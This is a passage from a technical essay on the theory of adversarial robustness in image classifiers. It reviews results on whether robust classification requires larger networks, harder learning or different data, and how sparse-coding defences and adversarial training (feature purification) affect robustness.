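| 101 | 42.0% | over 99.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 2.3% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | 0.003% |

Nakkiran proves a tradeoff for all classifiers that add up some subset of the coordinates with equal weights:

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

Here γ depends on the radius r but not on n. With the mean corrected to 0.02, γ equals (r − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)), or about 0.16 at radius 0.5. The proof compares two probabilities for a sum of k coordinates. The clean error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates disagree with the label. The share of inputs that withstand the attack is at most exp(−k(r − 0.02)²/2), which equals (0.49^k)^γ.

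This bound is loose because a sum usually errs when slightly more than half of its coordinates disagree, not all of them. At a clean error of 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the robust error is at least about 52%. But reaching that clean error takes about 13,500 coordinates, and with that many the attack succeeds on practically every input.

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier given an example in which no classifier of any kind is both accurate and robust. In Construction 1, a classifier can be both if it rounds its input. A tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in trained models might therefore come from the models rather than the data. Nakkiran acknowledges that Construction 1 may be unsatisfying because its "complex" classifier only cleans up the input before doing the same sum.

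### When the robust features require a hard computation

Construction 2 removes that shortcut. It starts from a function g that turns n bits into one bit and whose value no fast algorithm can predict noticeably better than guessing. The input consists of n random bits z and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z), where ε is small. The label is g(z).

A classifier that uses only the extra coordinate has zero clean error. An l-infinity attacker with radius ε can set that coordinate to zero whatever the label, and the classifier must then compute g(z) from z. Rounding still recovers the bits of z at any radius below one half, so a classifier with zero robust error exists, but every fast classifier has a robust error of nearly 50%.

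Such functions exist because there are 2^(2^n) different functions of n bits and far fewer short programs. A random function will almost certainly have no short program that even approximates it. The robust classifier can always use a lookup table with 2^n rows, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 10^30 for n = 100. A fully connected network takes roughly as many steps as it has parameters, so it would also need exponentially many parameters. Here, unlike in the sparse model, robustness requires both running time and capacity.

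In this simple version, the fragile coordinate looks different from the others. The formal version replaces it with n pairs of numbers. Each number on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but the difference within a pair (wrapping around at 1) is 0 or 2ε, depending on the label. Another n pairs encode the bits of z as differences of 0 or ½. An attacker can remove a difference of 2ε by moving both numbers by ε, but with ε below 1/8 this can't make a difference of ½ look like 0. The repetition also makes the simple classifier robust to random noise, which is closer to how real networks behave.

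Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to appear in nature. A random function has no structure to exploit, whereas people can label photographs at a glance. He argues that g only needs to be hard for the classifiers currently in use, such as neural networks up to a certain size. That assumption is more plausible, but it no longer implies an exponential gap, since a somewhat larger network might compute g. It also assumes an answer to the question at issue, because robust error in Construction 2 is simply the error on a different task, predicting g from z. The construction doesn't show how complex a classifier for photographs must be if it ignores every feature that an attacker can erase.

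### Fitting the training data robustly is much cheaper

A network can be robust on its training examples without being robust on new ones. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that robustness on new examples can require exponentially more parameters than robustness on training examples.

Suppose there are N training points in d dimensions, points with different labels are at least 2ε apart, and the perturbation radius is less than ε/2. Li and colleagues show that a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation. The network has a block of about d parameters for each training point labelled +1. Each block measures the input's distance from its point, and outputs more than 3/4 within the perturbation radius and less than 1/(2N) beyond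 a somewhat larger distance. The network adds the blocks' outputs, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 5/2, so the result is at least ½ near any positive training point and at most −½ near any negative one.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million. The paper's corresponding lower bound, √(Nd), is about 12,000. A network of either size is feasible, but a network built this way only memorises. It labels any new image −1 if the image is far from all the positive training images.

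The network size needed for robust fitting also depends on the radius. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the radius as ρ, its ratio to half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robust fitting takes about as many parameters as ordinary fitting. For data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that threshold is tiny, about 7 in 100 million. For larger l2 radii, some datasets require a first hidden layer whose width is at least ρ² times the smaller of N − 1 and d. At ρ = 0.5, with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that minimum is a modest 768 units.

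Li and colleagues suggested that the large width of their construction could explain why wider networks do better in adversarial training, if their upper bound is tight. The bound isn't tight for small radii, because a result from *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) implies that a width of about log N is enough when the radius ρ is below 1/√d.

### Low robust error on new inputs can take exponential size

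For new inputs, Li and colleagues use a design close to Construction 2. They start with a grid in d − 1 dimensions, with K positions along each axis, where K is 1/(2ε) rounded down. They give each of the K^(d−1) grid points an arbitrary label, then add a last coordinate slightly above ½ for points labelled +1 and slightly below ½ for points labelled −1.

A linear classifier that compares the last coordinate with ½ has a clean error of zero. More generally, a learner can find an accurate linear classifier for linearly separable data in polynomial time, from a number of examples proportional to d. The two classes are also well separated, because points with different labels occupy different grid positions at least 2ε apart. Even so, for some labellings every small network has a substantial robust error:

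1. The attacker sets the last coordinate to exactly ½. A robust classifier then has to infer the label from the grid position alone.
2. Suppose that, for every possible labelling, some network with at most M parameters is robust. A single larger architecture, with at most M³ parameters, contains all of these networks, so it can produce every labelling if its weights are set suitably.
3. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Here it would have to be at least K^(d−1). For ReLU networks, however, the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so M must be exponential in d.
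4. If the classifier may get up to 10% of the grid points wrong, a counting argument shows that the VC dimension must still be at least one twentieth of K^(d−1).

The classifier therefore needs at least on the order of K^((d−1)/6) parameters. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, this is about 10^154 even with only two positions per axis, ignoring constants. The same argument applies to any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, so switching to another standard architecture would not avoid the bound.

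The theorem covers the uniform distribution on these grid points and any distribution that gives every part of the set at least some fraction μ of its uniform share. The guaranteed robust error shrinks in proportion to μ. Photographs are distributed very differently. In the two-position example, all 2^3071 combinations of values would have to occur, and most of them would look like static. The theorem also doesn't imply that every labelling is hard to classify robustly. If the label depends only on which of the two positions the first coordinate takes, a classifier can be robust by rounding that coordinate.

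Li and colleagues therefore also consider data that lies on a k-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional space around it. They cite work that compressed MNIST digits from 784 pixel values to about 10 numbers. If k is small, the network size needed for robustness is roughly exponential in k rather than d, with additional logarithmic factors in d. They also prove a lower bound on this size of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2) for l-infinity perturbations.

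This lower bound grows with k only if ε is less than ½√(k/d), which is about 0.056 for MNIST (k = 10, d = 784). *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distance between differently labelled MNIST training images as 0.737. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.37, which is too large for the bound to be informative. The bound also doesn't guarantee that an accurate classifier for the same data would be smaller, so it doesn't establish a complexity gap between accuracy and robustness.

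### A small robust classifier can be hard to find

In other tasks a small, fast robust classifier exists, but no efficient method can learn it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) showed in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a lack of data need not be the obstacle. If at least one of a finite set of candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited time can find a robust one by testing them all, and the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

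They then constructed a task on which a linear classifier is accurate and easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many steps in the statistical query model. In this model, a learning algorithm can use only approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The robust signal lies in a hidden low-dimensional subspace, where the two classes are far apart but share many of the same averages.

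Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, used cryptography to construct a classification task that no efficient learner can learn to solve robustly. The inputs are strings of bits, and the attacker can flip a limited number of them. Each input contains a random string x and a bit that is either F(x) or its opposite, depending on the label. F is a pseudorandom function, which anyone with a short secret key can compute but which looks random to everyone else. An error-correcting code protects x and this bit, while a separate, unprotected bit reveals the label. Once the attacker erases the unprotected bit, an efficient learner without the key can do no better than guess. A classifier with the key can still decode x and the protected bit and compare that bit with F(x), even if an eighth of the input bits have changed.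 Construction 2 replaces F with a function too hard for any fast algorithm, so no efficient robust classifier exists.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be surprised to find cryptography in natural image tasks, so they suggest that if such a task has an efficient robust classifier, there is probably an efficient way to learn one. Their definition of "hard to learn" weakens this argument, because it requires a single efficient attack that defeats every efficiently learned classifier. The converse also doesn't cover tasks whose robust classifiers are all inefficient.

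Complexity can matter for learning even when a simple robust classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the worst-case number of examples needed to learn a class robustly is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Their method trains classifiers on many subsets of the data and combines them by voting, so the result may be more complex than any member of the class. They cite a 2019 proof by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that, for one class with a VC dimension of 1 and a suitable set of allowed perturbations, no learner can succeed if it must choose its classifier from that class.

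### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

These theorems show that a small robust network may not exist even when a small accurate network does and the classes are well separated. But to show that a particular task requires a large network for robustness, one would need evidence that the task resembles the theorems' constructions.

Separation between classes is, on its own, a poor guide to how complex a robust classifier must be. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, about seven times the usual perturbation radius. They proved that when classes are separated, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust, but their proof doesn't limit how much information that classifier has to store. Li and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, separated data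 require exponentially large networks even for a low clean error. But networks of ordinary size classify photographs accurately, so photographs are far from the worst case for clean error and may also be far from the worst case for robust error.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, checked whether CIFAR-10 has the structure used in these constructions. They point out that proofs of this kind often encode the label in a small feature that is easily erased, after which only a hard function can recover the label. To find such features, they split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on subsets of the components.

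| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

Using only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, a standard network reached 86% accuracy, but a network trained for robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). So CIFAR-10 does have low-variance features that help accuracy much more than robustness.

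The resemblance to Construction 2 is only partial. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of an image that carries 2% of the variance has a typical l2 length of about 2. An attack of length 0.14 can't erase that part, although it may erase the smaller differences between classes within it. The last 1,024 components, with a typical length of about 0.2, are more like the fragile coordinate in the construction, but they support much lower accuracy.

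The experiments also didn't point to a shortage of capacity. The standard network trained on the first 16 components classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, so its difficulty was with new images. Prach and Lampert also trained networks whose output can change by no more than the input does. These fitted the full CIFAR-10 training set robustly, in one case almost perfectly even at an l2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect larger models to help once there is far more training data. The exponential lower bound, however, concerns how large a network must be to classify new images robustly, and fitting 50,000 training images doesn't settle that.

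## What must be true of the data for the argument to hold?

The thresholding classifier is more robust than every linear one only if the data and the attack meet certain conditions:

- a gap separates inactive coefficients from active ones;
- the noise stays below the threshold;
- the radius is smaller than the gap;
- the classifier knows the dictionary, and the features in it barely overlap;
- the label depends on many features, of which only a few are active in any one input.

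The condition on the label matters most for the question of complexity, because without it a linear classifier can be just as robust.

### Gap, noise and radius

In the earlier example with 10,000 features, inactive coefficients are 0, active ones have size 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. Suppose that each input also has twenty features of size 0.099, ten of which raise the true score and ten of which lower it. They cancel out, so they don't affect the label, and the thresholding classifier ignores them. But an attacker can raise the ten that favour the wrong label to 0.1 with a perturbation of length 0.0032. The classifier then counts those ten in full, and the score moves by 1. If there were a clean gap between inactive and active coefficients, a perturbation of that length would move the score by at most 0.016.

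A ReLU unit avoids this jump because its output starts from zero at the threshold. But subtracting the threshold distorts the active features. With a threshold of 0.1, a feature of size 1 counts nine times as much as one of size 0.2, when it should count five times as much. A gap lets the classifier discard small values without distorting large ones.

The noise must be small, because it can move inactive coordinates closer to the threshold and leave a smaller gap for an attack to cross. If the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02, about five inactive coordinates in a typical input exceed 0.07, and an attack of length 0.03 can push one of them over the threshold. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 450 inactive coordinates cross the threshold without any attack, and the clean error rises to nearly 40%.

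Allen-Zhu and Li allow two kinds of noise. One is normally distributed and can be longer than the signal. The other consists of spikes on individual features, which can be as large as 1/k^0.501, while the smallest active feature has size 1/√k. For k = 25, spikes can reach 0.199 and active features can be as small as 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 would not remove the largest spikes. The maximum spike size falls below half the smallest active value only when k exceeds 2^1000. For realistic k, the thresholding argument therefore needs a stricter limit on spikes than the paper states.

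When the radius reaches the gap, the possible shift in the score jumps under the l-infinity norm but grows gradually under the l2 norm. If M is the identity, an attacker with an l-infinity radius just below 0.1 can move only the 25 active terms and shift the score by at most 2.5. At 0.1, all 9,975 inactive coordinates can cross the threshold together, and the possible shift rises to about 1,000. Under the l2 norm, pushing n inactive coordinates to the threshold takes a perturbation of length 0.1√n, so each additional coordinate requires a larger radius.

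### A dictionary with little overlap

If the dictionary's columns are not orthogonal, active features add to the coefficients that the thresholding classifier computes for inactive ones. When the inner product of two columns can be as large as μ, the 25 active features can add up to 25 × 0.2 × μ = 5μ to an inactive coefficient. In the worst case, μ = 0.02 is therefore enough to reach the threshold of 0.1. With random signs, the added amount is usually nearer 0.02 than 0.1, but it still reduces how much noise and adversarial perturbation the classifier can tolerate.

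One alternative is to estimate all the coefficients together. The Lasso does this by choosing the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the dictionary and λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse answers. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied a linear classifier on top of this encoder. For approximately sparse inputs, they cite a guarantee that holds when the number of active features is below (1 + 1/μ)/3. With 25 active features, that requires an overlap below 0.0135, so the worst-case requirement is no looser than for simple thresholding.

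The classifier also has to use the right dictionary. If the dictionary is a random set of perpendicular directions, an input of length 1 has 10,000 coefficients of about 0.01 each. None is close to 0.1, so thresholding deletes the whole signal.

### Sparse inputs and sparse label weights

A sparse input is different from sparse label weights. An input is sparse if few of its features are active, while the label weights are sparse if few features affect the label.

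If s features affect the label, each with weight +1 or −1, then ‖w‖₂ = √s and ‖w‖₁ = s. With M again the identity, the dual-norm formula implies that an attack of radius r can move a linear score by r√s in the l2 norm and rs in the l-infinity norm. For a thresholding classifier, only the label features active in the input contribute to the shift, so if a of them are active, the shifts are r√a and ra. Thresholding therefore increases the tolerable radius by a factor of √(s/a) in the l2 norm and s/a in the l-infinity norm.

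The table gives the smallest radius at which some input can flip, for active features of size 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1.

| Features that affect the label | Of these, active in each input | Linear, l2 | Thresholding, l2 | Linear, l-infinity | Thresholding, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
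| 25 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With 25 label features that are always active, the two classifiers are equally robust, no matter how many other features the input contains. With a single label feature, the linear classifier is more robust. It withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.2, which is the best possible because inputs with opposite labels can be 0.4 apart. The thresholding classifier fails at 0.1, where an attacker can push the one useful coefficient below the threshold, which makes the score zero.

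The features that affect the label must not only be few but also each be active in most inputs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, all features are about equally rare, so if only 1,000 of the 10,000 features affected the label, an average input would have 2.5 of them active, and the ratio s/a would still be 400. With fewer than 400 label features, more than a third of inputs would have none active, and nothing in those inputs would determine the label.

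Whether robustness needs a nonlinear classifier depends on the task. If a lending decision depends only on income and debt, two features that every applicant has, thresholding would add little robustness to a linear rule. Recognising objects in photographs is more like the sparse model, if each object can show any of many parts and textures but any one photograph contains only a few.

### How sparse are real images?

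Allen-Zhu and Li tested their data model on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used the Lasso to reconstruct each image from the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, an early image network. The reconstructions they display used, on average, at most 4.05% of the features. Reconstructions using features from ordinary training were also sparse, but less so.

If 4.05% of features are active and all features matter equally for the label, the model predicts that thresholding increases the tolerable l2 radius by a factor of about 5, or √(1/0.0405), which is useful but much less than the factor of 20 in the example. The measured sparsity also fails the theorem's requirement that k be below √d. When a dictionary has more than about 610 features, 4.05% of d exceeds √d, and a convolutional layer applied to a whole image has thousands of features.

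The experiment tests only whether the images are sparse. It doesn't measure the gap between small and large coefficients, or how many features the label depends on. Sulam and colleagues did measure a gap, which they call the "encoder gap". The Lasso leaves out a feature when its correlation with the unexplained part of the image is below λ, and the encoder gap is the margin by which all but s of the features stay below λ. Using dictionaries learned from the data, they found a positive gap for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Increasing s or λ widens the gap, but a larger s weakens the guarantee when features overlap, and a larger λ makes the representation less informative.

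### Defences built on sparsity

Several groups have built sparsity into real classifiers. Because discarding small coefficients can keep a gradient attack from making progress, their results are much stronger evidence if the attack was designed with the defence in mind.

In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues placed a wavelet filter in front of a four-layer MNIST network and retrained the network on filtered images. The filter kept the largest 3.5% of coefficients. They adapted their attacks to the filter by trying three ways of passing gradients through it, with up to 100 random restarts, and reported the most damaging attack. At an l-infinity radius of 0.2, the filter raised accuracy under attack from 5.12% to 61.04%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 98.97%. The filter has no learned parameters, so the gain came from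 its nonlinearity rather than from added capacity.

The result depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Against the group's best single-step attack, the filtered network still answered correctly 78.27% of the time. An earlier short paper on the method, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), used only single-step attacks and reported 84.04% at the larger radius of 0.25.

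Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to CIFAR-10. They learned a dictionary of 500 features for 4-by-4-pixel patches and kept the 15 largest coefficients for each patch. They then set to zero any coefficient smaller than three times the largest change an l-infinity attack of radius 8/255 could make to it, and replaced each of the others with its sign times a fixed factor for that feature. A decoder network converted the result into an image-sized input for a standard classifier. They trained only on clean images.

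| Defence | Clean accuracy | l-infinity radius 8/255 | l2 radius 0.6 | l1 radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| Sparse coding front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The adversarially trained network was trained only against l-infinity attacks, which partly explains its weaker results in the other norms. Bakiskan and colleagues adapted their attacks to the front end by replacing its jumps with smooth approximations when computing gradients and by passing gradients through coefficients that the filter had dropped. Worst-case accuracy may still be lower than they measured. Increasing the number of random restarts from 10 to 100 cut accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%, so even 100 restarts may not have found the most harmful perturbations.

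Two details fit poorly with the theory. First, a dictionary of 500 features in 48 dimensions can't be nearly orthogonal, since some pair must have an inner product of at least 0.137 in absolute value. Second, accuracy under the strongest attacks tested stayed between about 33% and 37% whether the front end kept one coefficient per patch or twenty. If the main benefit came from limiting how many coefficients an attacker can change, keeping fewer should have helped. The threshold and the rounding to signs may matter more.

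Sulam and colleagues avoided the problem of weak attacks by proving a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. An l2 perturbation can't change the predicted class if its length is at most the smaller of

τ/2 and ρ√(1 − η)/c

Here τ is the encoder gap, ρ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up, η measures the overlap between features, and c is the largest l2 distance between two classes' weights. If the perturbation is smaller than τ/2, the attack can't add features to the representation beyond the allowed s. The second term is the dual-norm formula applied to the encoded features. Certified accuracy was reported only for MNIST, where on 200 test images it was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. But the certified radius can't exceed λ/2, which was 0.1 or 0.15 in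 their two models. Their model had 256 features in 784 dimensions and a training penalty on overlap, so its features could be much closer to orthogonal than those in Bakiskan and colleagues' dictionary.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses sparse weights instead of sparse inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes an image by its position along a few directions in which the images vary most. Ordinary components usually involve every pixel, whereas sparse PCA builds each one from a small subset, here about 5% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. A component of length 1 with 39 nonzero weights has an l1 norm of at most 6.2, compared with up to 28 for one using every pixel. An l-infinity attacker therefore has less influence on each sparse component.

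Under a single-step l-infinity attack of radius 0.1 on MNIST, a small network stayed above 95% accuracy with sparse PCA components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. The advantage was smaller for l2 attacks. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity reduces the effect of l2 attacks too, but their proof doesn't establish this, because ordinary components are perpendicular and have length 1, which already gives the smallest possible bound on how much the projection can stretch a perturbation. Their gradient attacks needed no adaptation, since gradients pass normally through the linear projection. Sparse PCA also kept a slight lead under a random-search attack.

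### Radii at which no classifier can be robust

The limits on robustness discussed so far come from the classifier. But if the data themselves rule out robustness at some radius, a more complex classifier can't help.

One family of arguments relies on a fact about high-dimensional spheres. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so nearly all points lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of the boundary of any given hemisphere. The isoperimetric inequality extends this result to any region that covers half the sphere, because the share of points within a given distance of such a region is at least as large as it is for a hemisphere.

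*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) limits how far most inputs can be from a classifier's errors. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, at least half of that sphere lies within about 2.33/√500 = 0.10 of a misclassified point, although the other class is 0.3 away. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles this distance, to 0.21. Yet a simple quadratic classifier can sum the squared coordinates to find an input's length and compare it with 1.15. This classifier makes no errors and withstands any l2 perturbation below 0.15. The theorem limits the robustness of classifiers that make some errors, but it doesn't show that every classifier must make them.

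Shafahi and colleagues gave a more general argument in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). For two classes on a sphere, it runs as follows:

1. Any classifier assigns at least half of the sphere to one of the two labels.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a fraction exp(−(d − 1)r²/2) of the sphere lies within r of that half.
3. Suppose the other class is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread. Then at least 1 − V·exp(−(d − 1)r²/2) of its inputs are either misclassified already or within r of a point that gets the wrong label.

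The result holds for every classifier, but it depends heavily on V. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and r = 0.1, the bound gives no information once V exceeds about 5 million. Fixing the signs of just 23 coordinates confines a class to 1/2^23 of the sphere, which makes V more than 8 million, and real images satisfy far more constraints than that.

The argument is weaker still in the setting most experiments use, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the attack has an l-infinity limit. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their bound becomes uninformative in high dimensions for any radius below 1. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves similar limits for uniformly distributed inputs, but states that neither its own results nor other known bounds cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Researchers have since tried to estimate from real datasets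 how close inputs must be to the errors of any imperfect classifier, and *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys this work.

### Concentrated classes and conflicting features

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that if a classifier has robust error at most δ at l2 radius r, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a region of volume at most C·exp(−dr). Here d is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. The bound holds because robustly classified inputs must lie inside their class's region, at least r from its boundary, and shrinking a high-dimensional region by r removes nearly all of its volume.

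This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the exponential shrinkage in volume follows from the setup, whether or not a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that no perturbation of size r takes them outside it. The data must then lie within a ball of radius 1 − r, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least exp(dr), where d is the dimension. The theorem adds only that the data's volume is small relative to the class's own region.

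Their result in the other direction is more useful. A robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own small set and inputs from one class rarely come within 2r of another class's set. In their example on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class is so dense at its centre that Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies about 1.57 from the fixed point, measured along the surface. A linear classifier with its boundary at distance 0.8 from that point therefore stays correct under perturbations of 0.6 on practically every input. In this case, robustness requires concentrated data but nothing more complex than a linear classifier.

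*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives an example where no such workaround exists. One strong coordinate equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with probability 95% and equals −y otherwise. Each of many weak coordinates equals ηy, where η is small, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak coordinates and η = 0.03, the sign of their sum alone predicts the label with an error of about 0.1%.

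An l-infinity attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate so that it looks exactly as if it came from the opposite class. Consider what this does to any classifier with a clean error of 1%:

1. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong coordinate contradicts the label. The classifier must get at least 80% of these right, so when the coordinates conflict it usually has to trust the weak ones.
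2. After the attack, the strong coordinate is still right in 95% of inputs, but the weak ones point to the wrong label. These inputs look just like the conflicting clean inputs of the opposite class.
3. The classifier therefore gets at least 80% of them wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has an error of 5% with or without the attack. No classifier, however complex, can be as robust and also have a 1% error on clean inputs, because attacked inputs of one class are indistinguishable from clean inputs of the other.

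### Does the separation of real images settle the matter?

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes don't overlap in this way. If the l-infinity separation of 0.212 that they measured between classes in the CIFAR-10 training set held for all images, their nearest-member classifier would withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.106, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. For two classes, the classifier's score is the difference between the input's distances to each class, divided by the separation. This score changes slowly with the input, so robustness doesn't require a sharply varying function.

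But separation within a sample is weak evidence about the whole distribution, because random points in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. If we drew 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' example, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4, over 60 times the attack radius, in at least one of the 10,000 weak coordinates. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. Measured separation rules out near-identical training images with different labels, but it can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

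Trained models provide better evidence. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust error of 24.7% at radius 8/255, so unless the attacks missed many harmful perturbations, the data allow robustness at that radius on at least three quarters of images. This result does not show how much lower the error could go.

Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, the available data may not be enough to find it. Prach and Lampert proved that for any training-set size, there is a family of two-class tasks across which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Yet for each task, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy, and a learner can easily find a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. A larger model doesn't help on these tasks, because the training data contain too little information to identify the robust classifier for a given task.

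## Will training find the robust classifier that a network can represent?

Even with unlimited data, training can fail to find a robust classifier that the network is large enough to represent. A robust network and a fragile one can both have almost no error on unperturbed inputs, and ordinary training, which uses only those inputs, may produce the fragile one.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in the sparse model, ordinary gradient descent gives their two-layer ReLU network a clean error near zero and a robust error near 100%. Adversarial training of the same network then brings the robust error close to zero. The number of parameters doesn't change, so in this case robustness depends on the training method and not on capacity.

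### How ordinary training makes each feature fragile

The network consists of pairs of ReLU units like those described earlier. Training starts from small random weights and goes through two phases.

In the first phase, neurons specialise. By chance, some neurons start out slightly better aligned than usual with one dictionary feature. Their weight on that feature grows faster than their other weights until it dominates. The network's accuracy stays near 50% throughout.

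In the second phase, the error falls, but each neuron also picks up a little of every other feature. The earlier example, in which 25 of the 10,000 features are active in each input, shows why.

1. A gradient step adds to a neuron's weights an average of y·x over the inputs that activate the neuron. (The average gives more weight to inputs that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, which this sketch ignores.)
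2. A specialised neuron is active when its own feature is. That feature is therefore present in all of these inputs, while any other feature is present in 24 out of 9,999, or 0.24%.
3. An active feature usually points towards the correct label, because it is one of the 25 terms that decide the label. Each step therefore pushes the neuron's weight on every feature in the direction of that feature's label weight, in proportion to how often the feature is present.
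4. The neuron ends up as its own feature plus about 0.24% of each of the others.

In general, the share is about k/d, where k is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. Allen-Zhu and Li call the added part a dense mixture because it combines all the features.

The mixture has almost no effect on unperturbed inputs. Only 25 of its 10,000 terms are active, and they add about 0.0025 to a typical neuron's response, compared with 0.2 from the neuron's own feature. But an attacker can change all 10,000 terms together. If each feature is one input coordinate, an l-infinity perturbation of radius r moves a neuron's own feature by r and the mixture by 25r. All 25 active neurons also shift in the same direction.

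The table gives the smallest radius at which some input flips in this example, assuming a share of exactly 0.0025 and the earlier threshold of 0.1.

| Classifier | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Thresholding, features with dense mixture | 0.026 | 0.0003 |
| Thresholding, pure features | 0.04 | 0.008 |

In the l-infinity norm, the mixture makes the classifier about 25 times more fragile. At radius 0.003, an attack flips the classifier's output on 96% of inputs if the features contain the mixture and on none if they are pure. In the l2 norm, the mixture shrinks the classifier's robust radius by only about a third.

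Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem holds for any number of training examples above some power of d, and for up to d^(log d) gradient steps (divided by the step size). Within that range, neither more data nor longer training removes the mixture. A robust network also minimises the training objective in their setting, but gradient descent doesn't reach it. Ordinary training adds the mixture even to neurons that start as pure features.

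The attack in the proof points along the sum of all features, each multiplied by its label weight. This direction depends on the data and not on the network's random starting weights, so the same perturbation, with its sign chosen according to the label, fools every network trained this way. This may help explain why attacks on one real network often work on another.

### How adversarial training removes the mixture

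Perturbing the inputs changes the averages in the gradient step. In the example, an unperturbed input pushes a specialised neuron towards its own feature by 0.032 on average and towards each other feature by 0.00008. An attack of l2 length 0.03 that points along the mixture and against the label subtracts 0.0003 from each of these pushes. The neuron's weight on its own feature still grows at nearly the same rate, but its weights on the other features now shrink.

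Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification and prove that it needs only a small change in the weights. As d grows, the squared distance the weights move during adversarial training becomes a vanishing fraction of their squared length. Training against the single-step fast gradient method is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation within the radius.

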